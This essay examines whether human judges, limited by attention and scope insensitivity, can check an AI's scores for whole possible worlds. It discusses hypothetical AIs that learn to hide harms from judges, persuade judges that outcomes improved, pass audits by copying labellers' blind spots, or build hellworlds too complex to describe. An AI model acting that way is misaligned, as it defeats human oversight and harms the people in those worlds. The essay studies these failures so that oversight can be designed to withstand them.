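# Can human judgement of whole possible worlds check an AI's value estimates?

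## What is being judged, and where the doubt comes from

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. In some approaches, an AI estimates how good various possible futures would be and then steers towards the better ones. These approaches depend on the estimates matching human values, and the natural way to check that is to ask people. But the AI scores a whole future, while a person can only judge pictures or a description of it. Much of the argument about this gap has taken place in posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites that alignment researchers use.

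### Worlds and scores

In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* entry illustrates this with a woman called Anne, who is sitting at her desk. Her situation is part of a larger one, the house, which is part of the neighbourhood, the city, and so on up to a single situation that includes all the others, which is the actual world. Things could also have gone differently (battles lost, children never conceived), and each complete alternative is another possible world. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing these alternatives are, but that dispute doesn't affect the question here. What matters is that a possible world is complete, so it includes everything that happens to everyone in it, whether or not anybody notices.

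A value estimate is an AI's score for how good a possible world is by human values. Suppose an AI has worked out one year of two worlds, A and B, each with ten billion people. It scores World A at 0.71 and World B at 0.64, where higher is better. How could a person test that ranking?

The obvious test is to ask a judge which of the two worlds is better and compare the answer with the AI's. The judge is the person whose verdict trains or tests the estimate, and they only need to rank the worlds, not give a number like 0.71. A single agreement is weak evidence, because a judge who understood nothing about either world and tossed a coin would agree with the AI half the time. The check is useful only if the verdict depends on what the two worlds are actually like.

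### Why anyone would ask a person

One reason to want such verdicts is to train the AI. Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes asking people many questions about whether one action or outcome is better than another, and fitting a model to the answers. At the time, the method had worked in Atari games and simple robotics tasks. Chatbot developers now use it routinely.

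In the usual set-up, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Engineers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes an answer x and returns a number r(x). They assume that a person prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))), and they adjust the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score has no meaning on its own. The engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model now replaces the person's judgement, and its scores also leave out whatever the person systematically overlooked.

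Judging a short answer is already hard. Irving and Askell say people get it wrong because of bias, lack of expertise (their example is whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice), and questions that need more thinking than anyone can do in the time, such as designing the best transit system. Still, the judge of a two-hundred-word answer reads the same text that the reward model scores, and if it contains a false claim or a broken program, somebody can look up the fact or run the code. When the AI scores a possible future, World A, the judge scores only a description of it, meaning whatever text, pictures or figures about it reach the judge. That verdict then goes into the training data as if it were a verdict on World A itself, and nobody can visit World A afterwards to check whether it was right.

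A person might also judge worlds to audit an AI after training, by ranking worlds that were not in its training data and checking how often the AI agrees. This is an independent test only if the auditor can see things that the people who labelled the training data could not. If both work from the same sort of description, an AI that has learned to reproduce the labellers' blind spots will also agree with the auditor, and will pass the audit despite its errors.

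The most ambitious use of human judgement is to define what the AI should aim at. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Rohin Shah, 2018) describes a scheme in which the AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. A utility function here is a rule that assigns a number to each way events could go. An AI that merely imitated people would at best match them, whereas one that had learned what they care about could do better. Shah treats the proposal only as a definition, so he can assume impractical resources, namely unlimited computing power and unlimited data about the person, including what they would do in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there. These assumptions remove the AI's limits on computation and data but leave the person's mental capacity unchanged.

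Readers of Shah's post doubted that people have a "true" utility function for the AI to find, since someone with different experiences would have ended up with different values. Shah answered that one could in theory rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and choose a utility function that ranks that sequence highest. Because such a ranking covers every course of action with all its consequences, it is a ranking of whole worlds. Its existence may be enough to define a utility function, but a check also requires that somebody can consult the ranking to decide between A and B.

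### The hidden genocide

*The Pointers Problem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), contains the best-known statement of the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to work out what he wants by showing him snapshots of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. He cannot examine entire worlds, so he relies on the pictures, video or descriptions he gets. Two of the worlds are much alike, except that in one a genocide is quietly taking place in some obscure country. He would certainly prefer the world without the genocide, but unless the AI already considers the difference important enough to point out, he will probably miss it and rank the two about equally.

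Now suppose the AI does include some mass graves, most likely in pictures of news broadcasts, since that is how such information usually spreads. Wentworth ranks those worlds low. After many rankings, the AI has evidence that he dislikes worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but no evidence that he dislikes worlds where they go unreported. It may conclude that he prefers genocides to be kept out of the news.

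Let h be the amount of harm in a world and p the share of that harm which reaches the judge. The judge cares about h but can base the verdict only on p × h. Suppose one world has 100 units of harm, of which 2 per cent shows, and another has 10 units, of which half shows. The judge sees 2 units in the first and 5 in the second, and so prefers the first, which has ten times the harm. An AI fitted to many such verdicts can improve a world's score by reducing either the harm or the share that shows, and it cannot tell from the labels which of these the judge wants. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, because they all contain the same error. *The pointers problem distilled*, a later summary on LessWrong, says roughly that such an AI would conclude that suffering must be acceptable as long as the human cannot see it.

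The AI in the story does not yet know what to put in the pictures, but it isn't lying or planning to mislead anyone. (When a search finds worlds that look superb under inspection but are terrible, they are usually called siren worlds.) One could object that a present-day AI has read enough human writing to know how people feel about genocide. I think it does know this, but that doesn't settle the matter.

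An AI trained to earn good verdicts can predict that people would hate a world containing genocide and still get no reward for showing them the genocide. If it chooses pictures of a world that show whatever the judge would care about, it already has the aim the check was supposed to establish.

Wentworth also considers a fix in which the AI could list its available actions, instead of showing pictures of worlds, and have people rank those actions directly. This would work for ideal reasoners with accurate models of the world and unlimited computing power. But actual people cannot work out all the effects of an AI's actions, may predict some wrongly, and may be unable to think about others.

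### Three limits in one example

The most obvious difficulty in the genocide story is that a world is big and a person has limited time. Wentworth conflates this with two other difficulties, and the three need to be separated because solving one can leave the others unsolved.

The quantity of evidence is the source of doubt that is easiest to address. Whether World A contains the mass graves is a matter of fact. If it does, a photograph would show them and the judge would understand what it meant, but the judge never gets to that photograph among the billions of others. More time, more judges or a better way of choosing what to look at would help.

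Other facts would escape even a judge with unlimited time, because no observation settles them. People value the happiness of strangers they will never meet, and someone who is smiling may not be happy. Wentworth calls such things latent variables, meaning features that are part of a person's picture of the world but that the person can only infer, never observe. In a review he later added to the post, he describes someone who pays to have names etched on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. If a worker leaves the names off, the customer might never find out, but the customer cared about the names being there, not just about believing they were.

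This limit changes somewhat when the world is hypothetical. World A is only something the AI has worked out, so the AI can state that a certain stranger in it is happy, and the judge no longer has to infer this from a face. But the judge now has to trust the AI's statement, and trust that the AI uses "happy" to mean what people mean by it.

The third limit is missing concepts. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model of the world. Even with every relevant fact and unlimited time, that thinker would not be able to form the facts into anything they could approve or condemn. World A might contain institutions, or kinds of minds, that a judge today lacks the concepts to understand in the same way. People can also care about something that turns out not to exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness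 of ghosts.

Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives a less exotic example. People talk about depression as if it were one underlying condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people could not understand this more detailed account, and an AI used only that account, with nothing in its model corresponding to "depression". The AI could do a great deal for the people affected, but it could not straightforwardly report whether depression had gone down. If it were rewarded according to the judge's verdict, it might settle for convincing the judge that depression had gone down.

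A reviewer of Wentworth's post replies that people are learners and have no fixed model of the world. A premodern thinker, for example, could have studied biology. This is a fair answer for concepts a judge could learn during the check, but a weaker one if the learning would take years, or if it would change what the judge cares about, since the verdict would then come from someone with different values.

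### Descriptions of constant size

Charlie Steiner, who writes on alignment, makes the related claim that people have to think in high-level descriptions of roughly constant size, however large the thing described. Someone deciding how to improve a room and someone deciding how the universe ought to go both hold a handful of considerations in mind. On this account, nobody can elicit a person's preferences over complete histories of the universe. He suggests that one can instead elicit opinions at many different scales, but admits that combining them into a single ranking of histories is tricky.

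Steiner offers this as an observation and reports no experiment. A 300-word description of a room can mention most of what is in it, but 300 words about ten billion people come to one word for every 33 million of them. If Steiner is even approximately right, the judge may feel equally well informed in both cases because the amount in mind is the same, so feeling that one has understood World A is poor evidence that one has.

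Wentworth's review seems to offer a solution. He says he never tries to estimate how good the whole world is, and doesn't need to. Suppose the value of a world is a sum of separate terms, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …, and a decision affects only X₃. Then he only has to compare f(X₃) under each option, because the other terms are the same and cancel. Most of what he does has no predictable effect on a random person in Mumbai, so he can value that person's happiness without having to think about it.

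This describes ordinary decisions well, and it would make the direct check workable for some pairs of worlds. If A and B were identical except that one had a malaria vaccine, a judge could ignore nearly everything and still rank them sensibly. The shortcut requires that the difference be small, that someone know where it lies, and that the terms be separate, so that the value of X₃ does not vary with the rest of the world. Two futures that an AI might bring about by different policies could easily differ for almost all of their ten billion inhabitants, in which case very few terms would cancel.

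### What a better verdict would be

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a right verdict and that the judge's verdict falls short of it. Demski finds the idea of a right verdict much less clear than it sounds. It is easy to say that people cannot evaluate their own values precisely, but the hard part, he writes, is to specify what evaluating them "more precisely" would mean. He calls this the amplified values problem. Amplification is the general term for procedures that help a judge reach a verdict drawing on more than one person could process, such as splitting a question among many people or having AI systems argue before the judge. Demski thinks any workable proposal has to define abstractly what it means to amplify a person's judgement and also give a concrete method for doing it.

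Irving and Askell give one candidate for the abstract part. On their account, the right answer is the one the judge would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone pointing out the judge's biases in a way that helps the judge avoid them. Philosophers call the end point of such a process reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are cautious about this idea, and cite the economist Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a human being as a perfectly rational creature inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such creature, removing the errors may not uncover a verdict that was already there. One commenter on Demski's post goes further and finds it odd to speak of an approximate value function when there is nothing specific for it to approximate.

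Demski's own, more modest suggestion is that an AI could rely on models that, according to human beliefs, track what people care about. He compares this to trusting a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in research psychology, training in philosophy and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust her over themselves to judge how depressed someone is, and would do so by their own standards of accuracy. With such an AI, the judge would examine its way of estimating a world rather than the world itself, which may be easier. But the judge would also need grounds for trusting the AI about things the judge cannot see, and it is hard to build up a track record on worlds that never happen.

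A judge who reads short descriptions of A and B might prefer B, change to A after a month with the details, and return to B after a year of study and argument. Only the second verdict agrees with the AI's estimates of 0.71 for A and 0.64 for B. Counting its disagreements with the other two as errors requires a reason to trust the judge's verdict at one time over another.

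## How much a person can take in, and how people weigh large numbers

### Ten bits a second

To rank two possible worlds, a judge must first take in something about each. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, so they ignore small variations in how hard the typist hits the keys, which don't change the text.

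Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. In a record solve the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, a rate of just under 12 bits per second. The record holder for memorising random binary digits took in about 5 bits per second, and the record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards about 18. The highest rates in their table, for reading and recognising objects, are 28 to 50 bits per second.

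The senses collect far more than this. The six million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so only about one bit in a hundred million affects what the person does. People rarely notice the loss. A glance at a street seems to give a sharp picture of the whole scene, although the eye resolves fine detail only within a few degrees of where it points. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist who draws entire cityscapes after a helicopter flight. Even if he got 1,000 buildings right, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have acquired only about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or 4 bits per second, and he actually gets details of the buildings wrong. A judge who watched a film of World A could likewise feel that they had seen it vividly but take in very little information about it.

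The main criticism of the 10-bit figure concerns movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to apply only to deliberate thinking. People steer their limbs largely without awareness, and the two critics think this work occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person processes. But Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the figure a similarly restricted meaning, as the speed at which a person can form distinctions and turn them into behaviour that changes the outcome of a given task.

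Ranking worlds is deliberate thinking, so the criticism doesn't undermine the estimate for this task. The verdict "A is better" is only one bit, which anyone can give in a moment, but the limit restricts how much information about the two worlds that verdict can depend on.

### A hundred and twenty-five million lifetimes

Suppose a judge studies World A for sixteen hours a day over eighty years and absorbs 10 bits every second. That comes to about 17 billion bits, or 1.7 bits for each of the ten billion inhabitants. The judge would learn the answers to fewer than two yes-or-no questions about a year of each person's life. At 50 bits per second, the judge would learn the answers to about eight.

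The exact rate hardly matters, though. Ten billion people living through one year live ten billion years in total, or 125 million lifetimes of eighty years. If each inhabitant's life contains R bits per second and the judge absorbs r bits per second, following every life takes 125 million × R/r lifetimes. For a judge who follows each life exactly as fully as the person living it, R equals r, so the answer is 125 million lifetimes whatever the rate. If Zheng and Meister's figure is ten times too low, R and r are both ten times higher and the answer stays the same. Even a judge who could absorb a life a hundred times faster than the person living it would need 1.25 million lifetimes.

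Actual checks would be much shorter. At 10 bits per second, a judge absorbs about 1.4 million bits in a forty-hour week, which is one bit for every 7,000 inhabitants of World A. If the judge spends half the week on World B, that falls to one bit for every 14,000 inhabitants.

A judge can learn something important about a world without following every life in it. Any whole number up to ten billion fits into 34 bits, so a judge can learn in three or four seconds exactly how many people in World A are in severe pain, if somebody else has counted them. What such a summary leaves out is a separate problem. Even if the judge can easily take in a figure of 200 million, it is unclear whether that figure would move them any more than 2 million would.

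### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected claims for damage to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists price such damage by contingent valuation, which means asking people in a survey what they would pay for something that isn't bought or sold. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test how well the method works.

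Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues recruited 1,205 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls for *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). The questionnaire described migratory waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil, and a proposed rule that would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another read 20,000, and a third read 200,000, but the questionnaires were otherwise identical. Each shopper then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay every year, in higher prices, for the nets.

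The team excluded 29 per cent of the answers, mostly from people who gave no figure or rejected the exercise, along with some implausibly large sums. Among the remaining 855, the average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The median was $25 in all three groups, and statistical tests found no difference between them. The average rose by 10 per cent when the number of birds rose a hundredfold, so the average per bird fell from 4 cents to less than 0.05 cents. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

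In a companion experiment with 1,607 shoppers, people would pay no more to limit the damage from all oil spills than from small ones alone. The form of the question did have a large effect. Of the people asked to name a sum, 3 per cent named $1,000 or more, while 34 per cent of those asked a yes-or-no question about paying $1,000 said yes.

Psychologists and economists use the term "scope insensitivity" for a failure to respond to quantity. Many alignment researchers know the bird study through a LessWrong post, *Scope Insensitivity*, which attributes the result to people picturing a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers. If what people would pay depends only on that picture, the number of birds can't change the amount.

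Exxon had an interest in discrediting the surveys, although Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, says that the company neither chose the topics nor influenced the work. The economist Richard Carson, who had helped develop the survey method, objects to the conclusion that people are by nature insensitive to scope. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), he concedes that a survey can produce the effect but blames the way researchers design and run it. People may doubt that a programme will work, or take a badly described good as a symbol of something larger. They may also reason sensibly about a question the researcher has misunderstood. If researchers ask one group what it would pay to protect a habitat for five endangered species, and ask another what it would pay to protect the same habitat for two of them, the second group may conclude that the other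 three will survive anyway and offer the same amount.

Carson also re-examined a famous earlier claim by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one small district. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that they differed by about 50 per cent, and that Kahneman had given no statistical test for the claim. As evidence against the bird study, he counted more than thirty tests that had asked separate groups of people about different quantities, and he argued that insensitivity to quantity was generally avoidable.

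Later evidence partly supports both camps. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, cites a review by Burrows and colleagues of 59 studies about things that people value without using, such as remote wilderness. In 27 of them, people did not offer reliably more money for a larger quantity. The same was true in 7 of the 11 studies that valued forests. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked people about preventing oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. Their basic analysis did not clearly show whether people would pay more to prevent larger spills. A judge may or may not, then, respond to a larger number.

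Responding at all is a low standard. Carson points out that his test covers only the direction of the difference, not how large it should be. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) takes up a later dispute about when a response to scope is adequate, not merely present. The size of a response can be expressed as an exponent e, where multiplying the quantity by k multiplies the payment by kᵉ. If payment rises in proportion to quantity, e is 1. The average payments for 2,000 and 200,000 birds give an e of about 0.02.

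Payments are also an imperfect guide to how someone would judge whole worlds. A household with $25 to spare cannot offer $2,500 for a hundred times as many birds, however much it cares about them, and a second lake near home may matter less to someone who already has one. Either effect would push e below 1 even if nobody made a mistake. A judge who ranks A and B spends nothing, so the surveys may overstate the problem. But tight budgets don't easily explain the flat response to the birds, since the typical shopper was willing to pay $25 for the smallest number and no more for the largest.

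### One victim and many

The bird study compared large numbers with larger ones. Paul Slovic, Daniel Västfjäll and other psychologists have studied how people respond to one person in need or a few. In Slovic's model, people can attend closely to a single individual and picture that person's situation. This attention and imagery produce feelings that move people to help. A group is harder to picture, so the feelings weaken as the number of people in need grows.

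Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues ran four studies on how compassion changes with the number of lives in danger, measuring feelings through self-reports and bodily responses (*Compassion Fade*, 2014). They linked the value people put on lives to the strength of those feelings, and concluded that compassion may start to decline with the second endangered life. In the third study, they reversed the decline by describing several lives in a more unified way.

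Other researchers have not always found the effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports no difference between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many, so we can't assume that any given judge will care less about two people than about one. The reversal in the third study is a bigger problem for using verdicts on whole worlds. If it holds, people can feel different amounts of concern about the same suffering, accurately described both times, depending only on whether the victims seem like a unit. An AI that learns from these verdicts would then partly learn how people react to styles of description.

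### Side by side

In both the bird study and the tests that Carson counted, each person saw only one quantity. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in the 1990s how much this can matter. He asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was the new-looking one and $20 if it was the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the new-looking one and $27 for the torn one. Hsee's explanation is that everyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but hardly anybody knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so people give the number no weight unless they can compare it with another.

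Economists had encountered the same issue. Carson recounts that Kahneman thought survey researchers had overlooked scope insensitivity because they asked the same people about several quantities. Boyle defends that practice in his foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study. He notes that shoppers normally see the alternatives they are choosing between, so showing each person only one level of harm demands more of them than a market does. He cites evidence that people respond more to quantity when they see several levels, but also some evidence that such surveys overstate the total more than single-level surveys do.

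The direct check on Worlds A and B already has this advantage because it compares them side by side. It would lose the advantage if judges scored World A one week and World B the next, or if different judges scored the two worlds.

Even when people see both quantities, the amount they would pay can grow more slowly than the quantity. Chung asked participants what they would pay to protect 20 per cent of the Amazon rainforest and what they would pay to protect 50 per cent. Half of them first spent nine minutes in a virtual forest, with a headset, a room heated to 32°C and the smell of wet soil. The others watched the same material as an ordinary video. Near the end, both groups saw satellite images that zoomed out to show the extent of each programme. The amount people would pay rose with forest area raised to the power of 0.59 for virtual reality and 0.58 for video, so both groups would pay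 roughly 70 per cent more for two and a half times as much forest.

That response is far stronger than the one to the birds, but the experiment cannot show what caused it. Everybody saw both programmes and no group read a plain written description, so the cause may have been the side-by-side format rather than the pictures. The headset's extra realism added almost nothing on average, so a more lifelike simulation of World A may not help a judge who struggles with its scale.

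A judge whose response to numbers follows an exponent of 0.59 can correctly rank two worlds that differ only in how many people suffer a certain harm, but can get the ranking wrong when the harms also differ in severity. Suppose World A contains a grave harm to 1 million people and World B a milder harm to 100 million. The judge responds to the hundredfold difference in numbers as if it were fifteenfold. If the grave harm is 50 times as bad for each victim and the harms simply add up, World B is twice as bad as World A, yet the judge will find World A more than three times as bad. The exponent was measured on payments for rainforest, and nobody has shown that it carries over to human suffering on this scale, so the calculation only illustrates how a partial response to numbers can reverse a ranking.

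Training a reward model on comparisons has a related weakness, because the gap between two scores reflects only the share of people who prefer one option. If 95 per cent prefer saving 2,100 birds to saving 2,000, that comparison on its own implies a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If 95 per cent also prefer saving 200,000 birds to saving 2,000, the gap is again 2.9, although the extra benefit is 1,980 times as large. Nearly everyone can see which number is bigger when the two are side by side, so their choices reveal little about how much the difference matters. An AI would have to learn the size of the difference in value from other questions, such as how many birds people would give up to prevent some other harm.

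### How people add up a population

People can go wrong by ignoring a number, but they may also notice every number and combine them by a rule that is hard to defend. Lucius Caviola and colleagues investigated the second problem in nine experiments with 5,776 participants, reported in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that asks how good or bad it is for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of welfare.

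Participants thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good on the whole. They considered it good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one. When they compared populations, they cared about both total welfare (everybody's welfare added together) and average welfare (the total divided by the number of people).

Because participants cared about average welfare, they preferred adding people who suffer to a world when this raised the average. For example, suppose 1,000 people each live at a welfare of −100, where anything below zero is a life of net suffering. Adding 1,000 people at −50 raises the average to −75, but nobody already there is better off, and 1,000 more people suffer. When the experimenters prompted participants to reflect, their preference for the population with the better total grew stronger.

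A failure to grasp large numbers can't explain this, since the same thing happens with a few people as with billions. Better arithmetic might not have changed the answers either, because participants who favoured the higher average may have calculated it correctly. Reflection did change some answers, which suggests that an AI would learn different things from quick judgements than from considered ones. It is less clear that reflection always improves people's answers, because philosophers still disagree about the right way to combine welfare.

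As described so far, Worlds A and B each have ten billion people, so whichever has the higher total also has the higher average. The choice between total and average starts to matter when an AI compares futures with different populations, and over a long enough period almost any two policies would lead to different numbers of people.

### Should anyone trust a verdict about billions?

The most famous case in population ethics is the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, which ranks populations by their total welfare, any population of people with excellent lives is worse than some much larger population in which every life is barely worth living. Many philosophers reject the total view because of this.

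John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), doubts that the revulsion is good evidence. He argues that no one has an intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, and that being an excellent philosopher doesn't help. Michael Huemer argues similarly in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008). When people try to imagine a billion lives and then ten billion, they picture much the same thing both times. Their reaction to that picture cannot reflect the tenfold difference, so it cannot show whether enough modest lives would outweigh a smaller number of splendid ones. The bird study's results are what one would expect if Broome and Huemer are right, although its subjects were shoppers answering a questionnaire, whereas philosophers have years to think.

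Huemer also argues for the supposedly repugnant verdict in steps that need no feel for large numbers. In a small example, the first world has one person with a welfare of 100. In the second, that person has 101, and 99 other people exist with lives at 1, just worth living. This seems to be an improvement, because the first person is better off and the others have lives that are good for them. In the third world, all 100 people live at 3. This looks like an improvement again, because the total rises from 200 to 300, the average rises from 2 to 3, and everyone is equal. If both steps are improvements, then 100 people at 3 are better than one person at 100. Repeating the argument with lower levels and bigger populations leads to Parfit's case.

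The usual reply is that rejecting all judgements about large populations would discard too much. Philosophers cannot measure goodness directly, so they test a theory of value by comparing its implications for particular cases with what people judge about those cases on reflection. The leading theories often agree about small, ordinary cases but disagree about very large populations. Rejecting judgements about large populations would therefore remove the evidence where the theories differ. It would also discard judgements that nearly everybody wants to keep, such as that it would be dreadful for ten billion people to live in torment.

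Some verdicts about large numbers may not depend on grasping the numbers. Theron Pummer argues this in *Intuitions about Large Number Cases* (2013). He asks whether any number of very mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, could be worse than two years of excruciating torture for one person. Many people say no, and Pummer argues that they have decent grounds for this that do not rely on imagining a vast crowd. The same response applies to the small version of Huemer's argument above. Someone who compares 100 lives at 3 with one life at 100, and still prefers the one life, is not confused about the size of 100. That person has to reject one of the two steps, or the assumption that a chain of improvements ends in something better.

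Broome and Huemer have the stronger case about strength of feeling. If someone is no more horrified by 200 million victims than by 2 million, that is no evidence that the two outcomes are equally bad. Their argument is weaker against a judge who understands the numbers, has a reason for the verdict and would give the same verdict if only a hundred people were affected.

What a disagreement between human judges and an AI shows depends on which side of this dispute is right. Suppose the AI scores a future with a trillion modest lives above one with ten billion excellent lives, and every judge ranks them the other way. On Broome's view, the judges' reaction counts for little, so the disagreement barely counts against the AI, but the same reasoning could excuse an AI with badly wrong values. On the opposite view, the disagreement is a serious warning, but the same warning would appear if the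 AI had correctly added up amounts of value too large for the judges to feel.

### What multiplication can repair

One remedy for weak feelings about large numbers is to multiply. The judge gives a weight to a single case of some harm, which a person can imagine, and someone then multiplies that weight by the number of cases. This fully corrects the response to the birds, provided the judge agrees that each bird matters as much as the last. It also corrects compassion fade, because the thousandth victim gets the same weight as the first, whatever the judge feels.

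Multiplication can't determine how much weight each harm should get, and a small error in the weights can change which world ranks as worse. Suppose two worlds are alike except that 5 million people go blind in World A and 20 million lose their hearing in World B. World B is worse if losing one's hearing is more than a quarter as bad as going blind. A judge who thinks it is 0.2 times as bad and a judge who thinks it is 0.3 times as bad will rank the worlds in opposite orders, even if both multiply correctly. Seeing the worlds side by side helps both judges notice that 20 million is more than 5 million, but it doesn't show them which weight is right.

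Adding up harms also assumes that they are separate. A genocide that kills a million people also destroys a language and a way of life, and multiplying the weight of one murder by a million leaves out that loss. A judge may also think, like Pummer's opponents of the hangnail trade, that no number of trivial harms adds up to a terrible one. Both objections are about how the parts of a world combine, so counting more carefully won't answer them.

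Using the sum also reduces the judge's part in the check to supplying weights for single cases and a rule for combining them, and a computer can do the rest. The counts of people harmed still come from the AI, and a judge cannot recount them with only one bit of attention for every 7,000 inhabitants.

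## Judging a world from a summary

A description of World A leaves out nearly everything in it, but a judgement based on the description could still be sound, because people don't care where every molecule is. Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and that they value high-level things such as humans and trees. Someone deciding which of two countries to live in wants to know whether each is safe, and whether they would be free and able to find work there. A few pages might cover most of that. If a world's value depends only on facts like these, a description can omit almost all the data about that world without leaving out anything that matters.

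Short descriptions also convey more than their length suggests, because readers fill in the rest. Wentworth compares this to a programming trick in which a short rule stands for an infinite list and the computer works out an entry only when a program uses it. A commenter on his post points out that someone with a general idea of cities and a few facts about Berlin can infer a lot about it. The judge of World A will fill gaps in the same way, using knowledge of the present world, and will be right only where the two worlds are alike.

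### What a description has to preserve

Let V be a world's value and d its description. Two worlds with the same description must get the same verdict, so the verdict is some function g(d). Suppose the judge sees worlds drawn at random from some range of possibilities. The mean squared error of the verdicts then splits into two parts:

E[(V − g(d))²] = E[Var(V | d)] + E[(E[V | d] − g(d))²]

Here E means an average, and Var(V | d) is the variance of value among worlds that share the description d. The last term is the judge's own error. It is zero if the judge always answers with E[V | d], the average value of the worlds that fit the description, so that is the best possible verdict. The remaining error, E[Var(V | d)], doesn't depend on g, so even a wiser judge couldn't reduce it. The objection that a world is too big to describe therefore holds only where value varies among worlds with the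 same description.

Worlds that share a description sometimes hardly differ in value. As an artificial example, suppose a world's value is the share of its people who live free of severe pain, and the description gives this share to the nearest per cent. Even if each world contains ten billion people, worlds with the same two-digit description differ in value by at most 0.01. If their values are spread evenly over that range, the variance is 0.01²/12, or about 0.000008, and the typical error is the square root of this, about 0.003. The AI's scores for Worlds A and B, 0.71 and 0.64, are 0.07 apart, so a judge who knew nothing else about either world could still test the ranking.

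Suppose that two equally likely worlds fit one description, and that one is worth 0 and the other 1. The best verdict is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way, so the remaining average squared error is 0.25. A verdict of 0.7 would raise it to 0.29. Even a thousand-page description of contented people and thriving towns would leave the error at 0.25 if the worlds differ only in whether anyone is allowed to leave and the description doesn't mention it.

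Adding true facts to a description can't increase the remaining error, but it can increase the judge's misjudgement, because someone who takes in 10 bits a second may miss the sentence that matters in a longer description. Multiplying harms by the number of victims corrects for weak feelings about large numbers, which reduces the judge's misjudgement, but it can't account for a harm that the description leaves out.

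A small remaining error can mislead because it is an average, so rare disasters may barely affect it. Suppose one in a thousand worlds that fit a glowing description is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1. The variance is only about 0.001, but an AI that searches for glowing descriptions may find the bad world far more often than one time in a thousand. The remaining error can also be zero because the description simply states the world's value. If the whole description is "World A is worth 0.71", and this is true, it leaves no uncertainty about the value, but a judge who repeats the figure hasn't checked it. For a direct check, the description has to consist of facts that the judge can evaluate without relying on the AI's score.

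### Could a world be terrible in a way nobody could describe?

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong considers the most extreme case in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019). He defines a hellworld as a world of very low value by human standards, perhaps one full of tortured simulated people, and it could still look good on the surface. If it were indescribable, every description a person could absorb would fit some acceptable world equally well.

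Armstrong first argues that such worlds must be possible. Only finitely many things can be described to people, and he thinks far fewer can be described to them without fundamentally changing their values. Nothing suggests that the worlds beyond those limits are all good, and a powerful AI trying to build a hellworld could make the hellish parts too complex to describe within them.

Armstrong then asks whether a trustworthy AI, which always speaks in ways that increase people's understanding, could summarise what it knows if it knows that a world is an indescribable hellworld. He thinks it could do more than state that fact. Human values are vague and changeable, so calling a world bad requires a procedure for settling what those values are, such as picking out the stable ones or working out what people would want after long reflection. The AI could name the value that the world violates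 and say which part of the procedure produced that value. If it could not do even this, Armstrong doubts that the world would violate human values, since those values come from people.

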